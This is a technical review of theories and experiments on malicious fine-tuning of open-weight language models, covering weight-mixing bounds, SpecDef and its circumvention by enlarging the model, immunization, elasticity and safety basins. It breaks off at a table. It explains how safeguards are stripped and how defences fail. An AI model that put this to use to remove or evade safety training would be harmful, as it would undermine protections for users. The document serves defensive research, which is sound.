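With $N$ invariant features and $S$ spurious features in total, and no overlap, the fraction in the formula is $(1-p)\sqrt{S} + N/\sqrt{S}$. As $S$ grows, the first term rises and the second falls. The fraction is smallest at $S = N/(1-p)$, which is 50 in the worked example. Of those 50 spurious features, 20 come from the original model and 30 from the harmful model.

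| Spurious features in the harmful model | Bound on safety accuracy, p = 0.9 | Harmful model alone, p = 0.9 | Bound on safety accuracy, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.4% | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| 30 | 92.2% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| 105 | 94.2% | 84.8% | 67.3% |
| 500 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 58.7% |

For comparison, the original model scores 94.2% at $p = 0.9$ and 86.8% at $p = 1$. The largest loss of safety that the formula can produce here at $p = 0.9$ is therefore two percentage points. Above 105 spurious features, the bound is higher than the original model's accuracy and no longer implies any loss.

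This happens because each spurious feature is still right 55% of the time and errs independently of the others, so a majority vote among a few hundred of them is very accurate. With 245 spurious features and no invariant ones, the supposedly harmful model is as safe as the original. At $p = 1$ spurious features carry no information in new settings, so Chen and colleagues are right that adding more of them always lowers the bound. They describe $p$ only as a constant related to the training data and don't estimate it for a language model.

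The problem is worse under the paper's own description of an aligned model, which has many invariant features and few spurious ones. If the original model has, say, 20 invariant features and 5 spurious ones, the bound at $p = 0.9$ never drops below 99.8%, however many spurious features the harmful model has, because that many invariant features are hard to outweigh.

The bound also can't fall below chance, because spurious features in this scheme are never systematically misleading. With two classes, the lowest possible bound is 50%, which is consistent with a model that is almost never safe but doesn't predict one.

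The theory would yield a prediction like that only if it included features that reliably point to the wrong answer, as when a model recognises a dangerous request and has learned to comply with it. Adding 10 such features to the harmful model in the worked example would take safety accuracy to about 44% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 4% at $\lambda = 0$. This seems a more natural picture of malicious fine-tuning than the one in the paper.

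### Theorem 2 and an impossible inequality

If an attacker can always destroy refusals, a defender might adopt a weaker goal. Chen and colleagues propose that safety training aim only to keep a model from producing harmful responses, rather than to make it refuse harmful requests, so a model that has become useless at everything would meet the goal.

Theorem 2 is meant to show that this is feasible. The feature counts now refer to the general task of answering ordinary instructions, and $\xi_G$ is accuracy on that task. According to the theorem, there are settings with $n_v > m_v$ and $n_s < m_s$ for which

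$$\xi_G(f_a) < \xi_G(f_o)$$

If the original model has fewer unreliable features and more reliable ones for general tasks than the harmful model does, an attack can make it worse at those tasks.

The proof reuses Lemma 1 and looks for a case where the mixture's fraction is smaller than the original's. It first replaces $m_v$ with the larger number $n_v$, which is legitimate, and observes that the mixture's fraction has the larger denominator. All that remains, on this approach, is to find counts for which its numerator is smaller too:

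$$(1-p)(n_s + m_s + 2n_{so}) + 2n_v + 2n_{vo} < (1-p)\,n_s + n_v$$

Subtract the right-hand side from both sides:

$$(1-p)(m_s + 2n_{so}) + n_v + 2n_{vo} < 0$$

Every term on the left is zero or positive, so no feature counts satisfy this, although Chen and colleagues write that solutions are easy to find when $m_s$ is small. For example, with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features in the original model and 0 and 30 in the harmful one, the first inequality becomes 15 < 7. The approach can't work because mixing adds votes, which never makes the numerator smaller. Accuracy can fall only if the denominator grows faster than the numerator.

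That can happen with the same numbers. At $\lambda = 0.5$, general accuracy falls from 94.2% to 92.2%, and counting every combination of votes exactly gives the same two figures. The example meets both conditions of the theorem, since 5 > 0 and 20 < 30. Theorem 2 claims only that such settings exist, so one example proves it. In this example, accuracy falls only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.55.

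The paper draws a much stronger conclusion than the theorem does, claiming that under these two conditions the attacked model "will perform worse" on general tasks. If the harmful model instead has 4 invariant and 21 spurious features, the conditions still hold, but the half-and-half mixture scores 98.0%, which is better than the original model. Lin and colleagues simulated almost the same pair with three classes. Their models had 5 and 4 invariant features, with 20 spurious features each, and scored 94.0% and 89.4%. The average of the two models scored 97.8%.

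A loss of two percentage points also falls far short of the aim of "completely impairing" the model. With no shared features, $p = 0.9$ and this original model, the half-and-half formula again allows a loss of at most two points.

### One formula, two conclusions

Lin and colleagues derived the equal-mixture formula to explain why mixing models usually helps, so Chen and colleagues have to rely on a narrow exception for the harmful model.

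Mixing can lower the score when the partner is much weaker than the original. If the original again has 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and the partner has 20 spurious features and no invariant ones, the mixture scores 92.4%, below the original's 94.2%. With one invariant feature in the partner, the mixture scores 94.4%, slightly above the original. With two, no number of spurious features can bring the mixture below the original. For this original model, Theorem 1 therefore shows a loss of safety only if the harmful model has lost virtually every reliable safety feature. That may be true of a model trained to comply with everything, but it is an additional assumption, and most of the conclusion depends on it.

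Shared spurious features are another exception, because two models that make the same mistakes can't correct each other. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding coloured patches to images of handwritten digits. During training, the colours predicted the digit perfectly, but in testing each colour cue failed with a set probability.

With 32 separate colour cues and a failure probability of 0.7, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. When all the patches carried a single cue, the networks scored 37.4% and 37.6%, and averaging gave 37.4%. The experiment averaged outputs, not weights, but the lack of gain with a single cue fits the theory.

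This second exception looks much more promising for an attack, since the harmful model probably shares a lot with the original. Overlap also has a far larger effect in the formula. If the harmful model has no invariant features and the same 20 spurious features as the original, the half-and-half mixture scores 76.7%, compared with 92.4% when its 20 spurious features are different. Yet Chen and colleagues assume the overlap is small and base their explanation on the number of spurious features instead.

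### What survives

That last case leads to a version of Theorem 1 that holds along the whole line. Suppose the harmful model keeps all the original's spurious features and drops all its invariant safety features. The shared features keep one vote each, the invariant ones have $\lambda^2$ votes, and the accuracy of the attacked model is

$$F_p\!\left(\frac{(1-p)\,n_s + \lambda^2\,n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}\right)$$

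This falls steadily as $\lambda$ goes from 1 to 0. With the usual numbers, it is 94% at $\lambda = 1$, 86% at 0.75, 77% at 0.5, 70% at 0.25 and 67% at 0. The attack adds no new features whose independent errors could help, so this doesn't rise at first, and the attacked model is never safer than the original.

The qualitative argument is therefore sound in at least one plausible case. Moving a model's weights towards those of a model that lacks the reliable safety features weakens their influence, and the model's answers depend more on cues that fail outside training.

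The same algebra applies to general ability if an attack removes reliable general features. An ordinary attack mostly leaves them in place, and Llama-2-13B-Chat lost less than one point on average in Yang and colleagues' tests. SDD is meant to make attacks remove these features, by training the model before release to answer harmful requests with good but irrelevant text.

Chen and colleagues present the theory mainly as the inspiration for this defence. They note that earlier defences came mostly from empirical observations, whereas their analysis suggested letting the attack proceed but making it destroy something the attacker needs. Their argument for how this would work is separate from the two theorems. An attacker trains the model to prefer a harmful answer to the one it would have given. They reason that if the original answer was high-quality text, the attack has to make high-quality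 text less likely, so the model gets worse at everything.

The printed derivation of this step is faulty because it attributes the decrease to the original answer's probability under a fixed optimal model, and training can't change that probability. The first half of the conclusion still holds. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so making the harmful answer more likely leaves less probability for the rest. Only experiments can show whether this also damages the model's answers to other prompts. In the paper's tests it did, and the MMLU score of a protected Llama-2-7b-chat fell from 47.0 to 29.3 after an attack. The size of that drop could not have been predicted from either theorem, because applying them requires counting a language model's invariant and spurious features. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that even measuring how far a model relies on each kind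 is hard on real data.

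## How many training steps an attack takes: results from optimisation theory

The mixing coefficient places a finished attack on a line, but it is unrelated to training time. A developer about to publish weights needs to know how long an attack takes, because a safeguard that lasts ten gradient steps is much less useful than one that lasts ten million. Optimisation theory studies how quickly gradient descent and similar methods reach a solution, so it seems the natural place to look.

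### An attack with a budget

In the 2024 paper that introduced strong and weak resistance, Rosati and colleagues write the attack as a formula:

$$\theta[t^*] = \arg\min_{\theta[t]}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta[t]}(X),\,Y)\big]$$

$X$ denotes the harmful prompts, $Y$ denotes the answers the attacker wants, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $t$ ranges over the training steps the attacker has the resources to run. The attacker keeps the weights from the step with the lowest harmful loss.

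Resistance is the first of four conditions for what they call an *immunized* model:

- *Resistance.* This can be strong or weak, as described earlier. One way to set the threshold of harm is to measure the safety-trained model before any attack.
- *Stability.* The model performs about as well on harmless tasks as it did without the protection.
- *Generalization.* The defender never sees the attacker's data, so the protection has to cover new examples of the same kind of harm and, ideally, other kinds of harm.
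- *Trainability.* Harmless fine-tuning still works, in about the same number of steps. This condition is optional.

They leave it open whether strong resistance is possible only in a model that nobody can train for anything.

The printed formula for strong resistance is too weak because it restricts only the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. A run could produce a harmful model at step 50 and an unusable one by step 500, and the attacker would keep the weights from step 50. The definition in words, that harmful training never results in a harmful model, is better.

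### How many steps are enough

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) relates the attacker's budget to the number of training steps an attack needs. The paper's step counts depend on the distance $D$ in weight space from the released model to a solution of the attacker's problem, and on a curvature constant $L$. Moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $Ld$.

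High curvature requires a small learning rate. For a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac{L}{2}\theta^2$, the curvature is $L$ and the gradient is $L\theta$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weight to $(1-\eta L)\theta$. If $\eta$ is above $2/L$, the weight overshoots zero and ends up further from it than it started. The standard safe choice is $\eta = 1/L$.

At that rate, each step lowers the loss by at least the squared size of the gradient divided by $2L$. The loss can't fall by more than $LD^2/2$ in total. If the gradient stayed above some small $\epsilon$ for $k$ steps, the loss would fall by more than $k\epsilon^2/(2L)$, so $k$ has to be smaller than $L^2D^2/\epsilon^2$. Gradient descent therefore finds a point with a gradient no larger than $\epsilon$ within

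$$k = \frac{(L\,D)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. The second formula assumes a convex loss, which has a single valley, and an accelerated method due to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, which adds momentum to gradient descent. It brings the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum in

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,D^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps. No method that uses only gradients can guarantee a better rate.

| Curvature L | Distance D | Gradient descent, gradient below 0.1 | Nesterov's method, loss within 0.1 |
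|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 steps | 14 steps |
| 10 | 2 | 40,000 steps | 28 steps |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100,000,000 steps | 141 steps |

Doubling the distance multiplies the first count by four and roughly doubles the second. Raising the curvature a hundredfold multiplies the first by 10,000 and the second by about ten. (The two methods have different targets, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

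Both formulas give a number of steps that is enough to reach the target, but an attacker may need far fewer. Rosati and colleagues write them with a "≥" sign, which makes them look like minimums, but the proofs only show that the target is met after that many steps. For the single weight above, with $L = 1{,}000$ and $D = 1$, the first formula gives 100 million steps, yet gradient descent with $\eta = 1/L$ reaches the exact solution in one step.

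For plain gradient descent, a true minimum number of steps follows from the size of each step, which is $\eta$ times the size of the gradient. If no gradient along the way is larger than $G$, covering the distance $D$ takes at least $D/(\eta G)$ steps, or $DL/G$ at $\eta = 1/L$. For the single weight, $G$ is $LD$, which correctly gives a minimum of one step. High curvature delays an attack only if the gradients on the way to the solution are small compared with $LD$.

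### Curvature in more than one direction

With many weights, the number of steps depends on how unequal the curvatures are. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 1 along another. The steep direction limits the learning rate to about 0.01. At that rate, the first weight reaches its target in one step, while the second keeps 99% of its error after each step and takes 459 steps to bring it below 1%. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100, is the *condition number* $\kappa$.

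*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition number $\kappa$ to define an immunized model in a much simpler setting, where the attacker trains only a linear layer on top of fixed linear features. The features must make $\kappa$ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, without raising $\kappa$ or hurting performance on the developer's own task. Whether such features exist depends on the two datasets. If their directions of greatest and least variation line up in the same order, no choice of features can slow training on one task while speeding it up on the other. This is discouraging for language models, because harmful and harmless answers are both fluent replies to requests and probably have a lot in common.

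Zheng and colleagues rely on a standard bound in which each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most $1 - 1/\kappa$. This bound, too, guarantees only a minimum amount of progress. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a weak guarantee doesn't prove that training is slow. In the example with two weights, an attacker who needs only the steep weight finishes in one step.

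Nguyen and colleagues derive lower bounds on the loss that remains after a given number of steps, which is the kind of bound a defender needs. A large $\kappa$ strengthens the bound, but large gradients along the path weaken it, so they also try to make the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights. Their bounds apply to gradient descent on a loss with a single valley and a limited learning rate. The bounds also depend on gradients that nobody knows until the attack has been run.

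### Three levers for the defender

The step-count formulas suggest where a defender could intervene, and Rosati and colleagues consider three possibilities.

The defender could put the model in a bad local minimum, a point where harmful loss is high but every small change to the weights raises it. Theory suggests that such points are rare in deep networks, and finding one is computationally intractable. The attacker could also escape by adding noise to training.

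Increasing the distance to the harmful solution looks more promising in theory. In Nesterov's formula, ten times the distance has about the same effect as 100 times the curvature. But Rosati and colleagues consider this distance inherently small, because pretraining has already brought the weights close to good solutions for a wide range of tasks, and fine-tuning only has to cover the rest. They also say that earlier attempts to push models away from harmful solutions, by running gradient steps in reverse, were ineffective. One of their own experiments is consistent with this: their defence worked about equally well whether or not the model had first been trained to forget the dangerous material. Training a model to forget changes how much the attacker has to relearn, though it isn't a direct measurement of distance in weight space.

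That leaves curvature, which a defender can raise almost without limit without changing the model's answers. They reject flattening the loss instead, because an attacker can compensate with a larger learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues would answer that an attacker can't raise the learning rate if the loss is flat in the harmful direction but steep in another, which is why they want both properties.

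### SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues used this idea to build SpecDef (Spectral Deformation). A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its *singular values*. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$, then adds a second matrix next to each that shrinks the same directions back. The two changes cancel, so the model computes the same function as before.

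The curvature does not cancel, because in a deep network some of the second derivatives that make it up contain the enlarged matrix as a factor. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature is at least that matrix's largest singular value times terms that depend on the rest of the network and on how well the directions line up.

For example, SpecDef with $\alpha = 1{,}000$ turns a one-weight model, $y = 3x$, into $y = 0.001 \times 3{,}000 \times x$. AdamW, the optimiser in most of the tests, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a single step on the small weight shifts the output by 1%. With $\alpha = 1{,}000{,}000$, the same step shifts the output by ten times its original value, which ruins the model. A much smaller learning rate would avoid this, but the rest of the model would then barely change,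 and at a low enough rate, rounding would erase the updates altogether.

In the main tests, SpecDef enlarged 25 singular values in each of five layers. Benchmark scores changed by no more than a point, even at $\alpha$ = 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmful questions and answers, checking them every ten steps. A run ended when a classifier rated more than 60% of answers harmful, or when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, which they counted as a collapse. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so doubling it raises the loss by 0.69. The table shows the average number of steps over three runs at the lowest and highest learning rates they tried.

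| Model and multiplier α | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 293 steps, no collapse | 40 steps, no collapse |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 | 33 steps, some runs collapse | 10 steps, some runs collapse |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | 13 steps, some runs collapse | 10 steps, all collapse |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000,000 | 10 steps, all collapse | 10 steps, all collapse |
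| GPT-OSS-20B, unmodified | 580 steps, no collapse | 193 steps, no collapse |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 1,000 | 16 steps, some runs collapse | 10 steps, all collapse |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 10,000 | 10 steps, all collapse | 10 steps, all collapse |

The attack on GPT-OSS-20B used LoRA, while the attack on Llama changed all the weights. For Llama, only the largest multiplier made every run collapse at every learning rate. SpecDef did better against *relearning*, in which the attacker restores dangerous biological knowledge that earlier training had removed. A multiplier of 10,000 was enough to make every relearning run collapse. Three optimisers designed to account for curvature or geometry also failed to defeat the defence.

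At a multiplier of 1,000, SpecDef can help the attacker. On GPT-OSS-20B at the lowest learning rate, at least one of the three runs crossed the harmfulness threshold without collapsing, after a few dozen steps at most, compared with 580 for the unmodified model. Rosati and colleagues expected this because the larger weights produce larger gradients. They recommend only multipliers high enough to cause collapse.

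The protected models in these experiments broke within a few steps instead of training slowly, so SpecDef looks more like a self-destruction defence, although the theory is about speed. The theory suggests that a patient attacker would lower the learning rate and train for longer. The tests covered only learning rates at which the unprotected model also learns, so they don't show how long that attack would take.

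Of the four conditions of 2024, SpecDef easily meets stability. It also generalizes, but only because it blocks training on any data, harmless or not. It therefore fails the optional trainability condition, and a developer who publishes weights for others to adapt would lose much of the benefit.

### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands this kind of protection can undo it. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in the protected model. The attacker can get an equivalent model whose largest singular value is only $M^{1/k}$ by making the model about $k$ times as large. If $M$ is a million, doubling the model's size reduces the largest singular value to 1,000, tripling it to 100, and a sixfold increase to 10. This trade-off favours the attacker, because if the defender squares $M$, the attacker can reach the same value with a model only twice as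 large as before.

A companion theorem shows that if the inputs are bounded and the other parts of the network are reasonably smooth, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while preserving the outputs. Any defence that raises curvature this way is therefore open to the same attack.

They measured what it takes to undo SpecDef on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small open model whose safeguards normally disappear within ten steps. When SpecDef was applied to all layers, undoing it required a model about four times as large at $\alpha$ = 100,000, six times at a million, and ten times at ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If Qi and colleagues' $0.20 attack became ten times as expensive, it would cost $2.

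Those figures are also only an upper limit on the number of training steps an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues think attacks of this general kind that take fewer steps are unlikely, but they concede that SpecDef isn't secure, and they don't try to disguise the changes to the weights. They recommend such methods for what they call the safety regime, where people might remove safeguards by accident, but not for the security regime, where someone is trying to remove them.

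The theorem covers only changes that preserve the model's outputs, so it does not apply to defences such as SDD, which changes the model's replies to harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues extend their conclusion to all methods that try to maximise the attacker's training time, but that extension depends on their less formal argument against the other two levers.

### How safety erodes in the first steps

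All the results so far concern how long it takes to reach the attacker's goal, but a model can become unsafe long before that. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, instead study how quickly the model's fit to safe answers worsens at the start of the run. They assume that the original model fits those answers perfectly, so the loss on them is flat at the starting point. The loss then rises with the square of the distance the weights move, mostly when they move along a small number of sensitive directions.

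Data directly related to safety push the weights along the sensitive directions from the first step. The distance moved along these directions grows in proportion to training time, so the damage grows with the square of training time. Benign data may at first push the weights almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the training loss then bends the path towards them. The distance then grows with the square of training time, and the damage with the fourth power. Doubling a short training run would therefore make the damage four times as large with harmful data and 16 times as large with benign data.

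This would explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can seem safe for a while and then stop being safe. But the result is local, so it holds only up to some time that the theory doesn't specify. If the harmless data overlap even slightly with the sensitive directions at the start, the bound also gives no guarantee for the very start of training. The main experiments tested other parts of the theory. They confirmed that there are few sensitive directions, and that in full fine-tuning, overlap with them mostly separates dangerous datasets from safe ones. With LoRA, overlap didn't clearly separate the two.

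### Elasticity

Optimisation theory describes how fast a model moves towards a solution but not why a solution should be so close. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a reason in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, which uses general text. They call this *elasticity*, and define a model as elastic if a simple procedure, with far less data than the alignment training used, brings it back close to its state before alignment.

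The theory treats a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so good compression is equivalent to low loss. Suppose a model is trained on a large pretraining set and a small alignment set, and a tiny third set is then added. According to the theorem, the model's fit to the alignment set changes about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining set, where $k$ is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment set changes about 1,000 times as fast. This is compared to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the weaker one stretches more.

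The factor of $k$ is correct, but the directions of the two changes are wrong. Ji and colleagues define their normalised compression rate so that a higher value is better, then interpret an increase as a deterioration. The proof also drops a term for the pretraining set that is as large as the one it keeps. With that term restored, the third set makes the fit to the pretraining data slightly worse and the fit to the alignment data better. This is because the theorem assumes the third set is unrelated to the other two, so that set only dilutes the pretraining data, whereas an attacker's data contradict the alignment data.

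The theorem also assumes that the model fits all the data at once, but in a real attack the model trains on the harmful examples last, with no other data mixed in. In Yang and colleagues' attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat, safety examples outnumbered harmful ones by about 1,000 to one, so a model that gave them all equal weight would still refuse about 99.9% of the time.

The experiments are better evidence. In one set, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster during the unsafe training and ended up lower. The scores levelled off after the initial drop. The drop was steeper for larger models (the versions compared had 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and for models with more pretraining. If this carries over to commercial safety training, adding more of the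 same training won't make a model more resistant to malicious fine-tuning.

Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as the model's arrival near its pretrained behaviour, but it could equally mean that the model had learned all it could from the unsafe examples. In another experiment, they trained models in stages and compared the loss when moving a later version back to an earlier one with the loss when moving forward. Going back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two directions used different target texts, each written by the version the model was moving towards, and some of the difference may be because the earlier versions' texts were easier to predict. They acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

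### Where the harmful solution lies

The theories differ on where an attack leads. Chen and colleagues place the near-optimal harmful model beyond the attacked one, on a line from the original model. Rosati and colleagues define the solution as any point where the attacker's training settles, which is probably nearby but could lie in any direction. Springer and colleagues don't assume an end point, because in their theory moving away from the original model along a sensitive direction is enough to do damage. Ji and colleagues place the end point behind the original model, at the behaviour it had before alignment.

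In the earlier two-weight example, the original model was at (2, 1) and the harmful one at (6, 9). If safety training had brought the model to (2, 1) from a pretrained model at (1, 0), elasticity would suggest an attack that heads back towards (1, 0), almost directly away from (6, 9). The two accounts could still describe different stages of one attack. A pretrained model has not learned to refuse, but it is far from optimal at answering harmful requests because it has had little training in following instructions. An attacker might remove the refusals by moving the weights back towards the pretrained model, then gain skill by moving them in another direction. Such a path would bend, like the earlier run through (5, 1).

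Many developers publish both the pretrained and the safety-trained weights, so researchers can check whether an attack moves a model's weights back towards the pretrained ones. They would need to interpret the result carefully, because Ji and colleagues' theory concerns behaviour, and models that behave alike can have very different weights. In an extreme case, SpecDef multiplies some singular values by a million without changing the model's answers. Distances and directions in weight space therefore depend partly on how a network is scaled, as does the mixing coefficient.

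## Do real models behave as if they moved along a line?

Chen and colleagues' theory depends on how models on the straight line behave, whether training stays close to that line, and whether pushing an attacked model's weights further in the same direction would make it more harmful. Most measurements are of models between two known endpoints, and some of the earliest come from image classification.

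### Mixing two versions of CLIP

CLIP can classify photos without any training on the categories in question, which researchers call zero-shot use. The mixture of its original and fine-tuned weights described earlier comes from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which introduced the method, WiSE-FT. Lin and colleagues list the accuracy on each of six test sets:

| Test set | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | Mixture |
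|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8% | 36.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2% | 46.3% | 53.9% |
| ObjectNet | 53.0% | 49.6% | 57.3% |
| Average of the last five | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% |

The mixture is more accurate than both endpoint models on every test set. If accuracy changed in proportion to the weights, no mixture could outperform both endpoints, so a model's position on the line is a poor guide to its behaviour.

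When two models' weights are averaged equally, one model can still influence the result more than the other. The fine-tuned CLIP was badly overconfident on unfamiliar pictures. On ImageNet-A it was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it with two methods that curb overconfidence, the mixture's average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.9%. Dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before mixing worked nearly as well. An attacker who trains for several epochs on a few harmful examples may well produce an overconfident model too, and that model could dominate a mixture even if its share is small.

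### Linear mode connectivity

Accuracy stayed high along the whole straight path between the two CLIPs. This property is *linear mode connectivity*, where a "mode" is a set of weights with low loss. Two models have it if nothing on the straight segment between them is much worse than the ends would suggest. For an original model $\theta_o$ and an attacked model $\theta_a$, the size of the worst bump in the loss $L$ is

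$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_o+(1-\lambda)\theta_a\big)-\lambda L(\theta_o)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_a)\Big]$$

and the models are connected if this is close to zero.

Good models don't always have this property. One counterexample is a network with two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by a second weight. The network then adds the two neurons' outputs. With first weights (1, −1) and second weights (1, −1), the network's output always equals its input. Swapping the two neurons gives first weights (−1, 1) and second weights (−1, 1), and the network still computes the same function. But averaging the weights of the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

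Two networks trained from separate random starts can differ in this way. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the original model, so the neurons mostly keep their places. Earlier work had also linked connectivity to a shared period of training.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found the same property among safety-trained language models. Most of the models were small transformers trained on an artificial language, in which some combinations of a task and its material count as unsafe and a special "null" token stands for refusal. One instruction-tuned model was given three kinds of safety training. Supervised training shows the model the wanted answer, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and unlearning also raises the loss on the worse answer. Straight paths in weight space connected the resulting models.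 Along the path from the supervised model to the unlearning model, jailbreaks succeeded less and less often, while accuracy on safe inputs held up.

An attacked model also starts as a copy of the original, so a straight path of working models probably connects the two. That makes the mixture in Assumption 1 less strange than it might look for a network with billions of weights. But the existence of this path is no evidence about the route that training took. The path also covers only the weights between the original and attacked models, while Assumption 1 places the harmful model beyond the attacked one.

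### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how safety changed as they moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions. The models had 7 or 8 billion weights and came from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna families. Each direction was scaled so that a step of size 1 would change each layer's weight vector by as much as its own length. At points along each direction, they measured the *attack success rate*, here the share of 80 harmful prompts that the model answered without a recognisable refusal phrase.

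Close to the original weights, the success rate stayed about where it started. Further out, it rose abruptly, almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the *safety basin* and found one in all four models, with wider basins in larger models. Scores on three MMLU subjects instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually on both sides. Souly and colleagues showed that counting refusal phrases can misclassify nonsense as compliance, but Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently where the success rate was high.

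The basin resembles the plateau in the worked example for Assumption 1, where safety accuracy barely fell until more than half of the original model was gone. But the resemblance is weak evidence for the theory because an attacker doesn't move in a random direction.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - S(\alpha)\big]\quad\text{over points with } S(\alpha)<100$$

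$S(\alpha)$ is the attack success rate in percent at distance $\alpha$, and the paper averages the score over three random directions. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3. (A second table in the same paper gives Vicuna 77.4.) Fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate on 520 test prompts from 0.2% to 85.2%, 90.2% and 95.4% respectively, and Vicuna's from 2.5% to 89.2%, 94.0% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but with only two models, a random ranking would have been correct half the time.

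The condition at the end of the formula is also a problem because it excludes points where safety has failed completely. Suppose the success rate is 5% inside the basin and 100% outside. VISAGE is 95 whether the basin ends at a distance of 0.1 or 0.4. Without the condition, the scores would be 19 and 76. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as a measure of depth and suggest studying width in later work, but width is probably more important for durability.

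The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, as well as the weights. Without its system prompt, an older version of Mistral dropped from 74.1 to 20.8 on the same score. Anyone who downloads a model can leave the system prompt out.

### A trajectory that had to look straight

The same researchers came close to mapping Chen and colleagues' line. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs, saved the model after each epoch, and plotted the attack success rate between the original and the final model. The model moved further from its starting point with each epoch and eventually left the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the training data, the model stayed inside the basin, and the attack success rate was 0.2%. For Vicuna trained on the mixed data, the rate was 1.3%.

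Peng and colleagues projected every saved model onto the line between the attack's start and end, so their plot would show the attack moving along that line however far the real path strayed from it. In the earlier two-weight example, a run went from (2, 1) to (5, 1) and then to (6, 9). Projection puts the middle point at (2.6, 2.2), 15% of the way along the line. By then the model has moved 3 units and is about 2.7 units away from the line.

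They did this because random directions miss nearly all the movement in training, and the standard way to find better ones took too much compute with 7 billion weights. Still, measuring each model's distance from the line would have taken little compute, and it would have shown whether the attack really followed a straight path.

### Along and across the alignment direction

Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity suggests that an attack restores the behaviour a model had before safety training. If the attack also returned the weights towards their earlier values, the change in weights would point from the chat model towards the pretrained one.

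In *AsFT*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples. They then computed the cosine of the angle between each resulting change in the weights and the *alignment direction*, which is the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned counterpart. A cosine of −1 would mean the model moved straight back toward its unaligned counterpart, and 0 would mean it moved at a right angle to the alignment direction. The cosines were between 0.00057 and 0.00073, which is an angle of about 89.96 degrees.

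The attacks evidently did not reverse the weight changes made by safety training, or even a small part of them. If refusal made up 1% of the squared length of the alignment direction and the attack undid exactly that part, the cosine would be −0.1. This doesn't refute elasticity, which concerns behaviour, not weights.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the right angle is itself meaningful, because random directions had a cosine of about 0.0085, more than ten times the one they measured. That comparison looks wrong, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles. A formula quoted by Peng and colleagues gives a typical cosine of $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ for two random directions among $n$ weights, which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. The random baseline is nearly 900 times that, so it can't have come from a plain comparison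 in the full space.

Their measurements of how far a model can move and stay safe are more useful:

| Model | Safe distance along the alignment direction | Safe distance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
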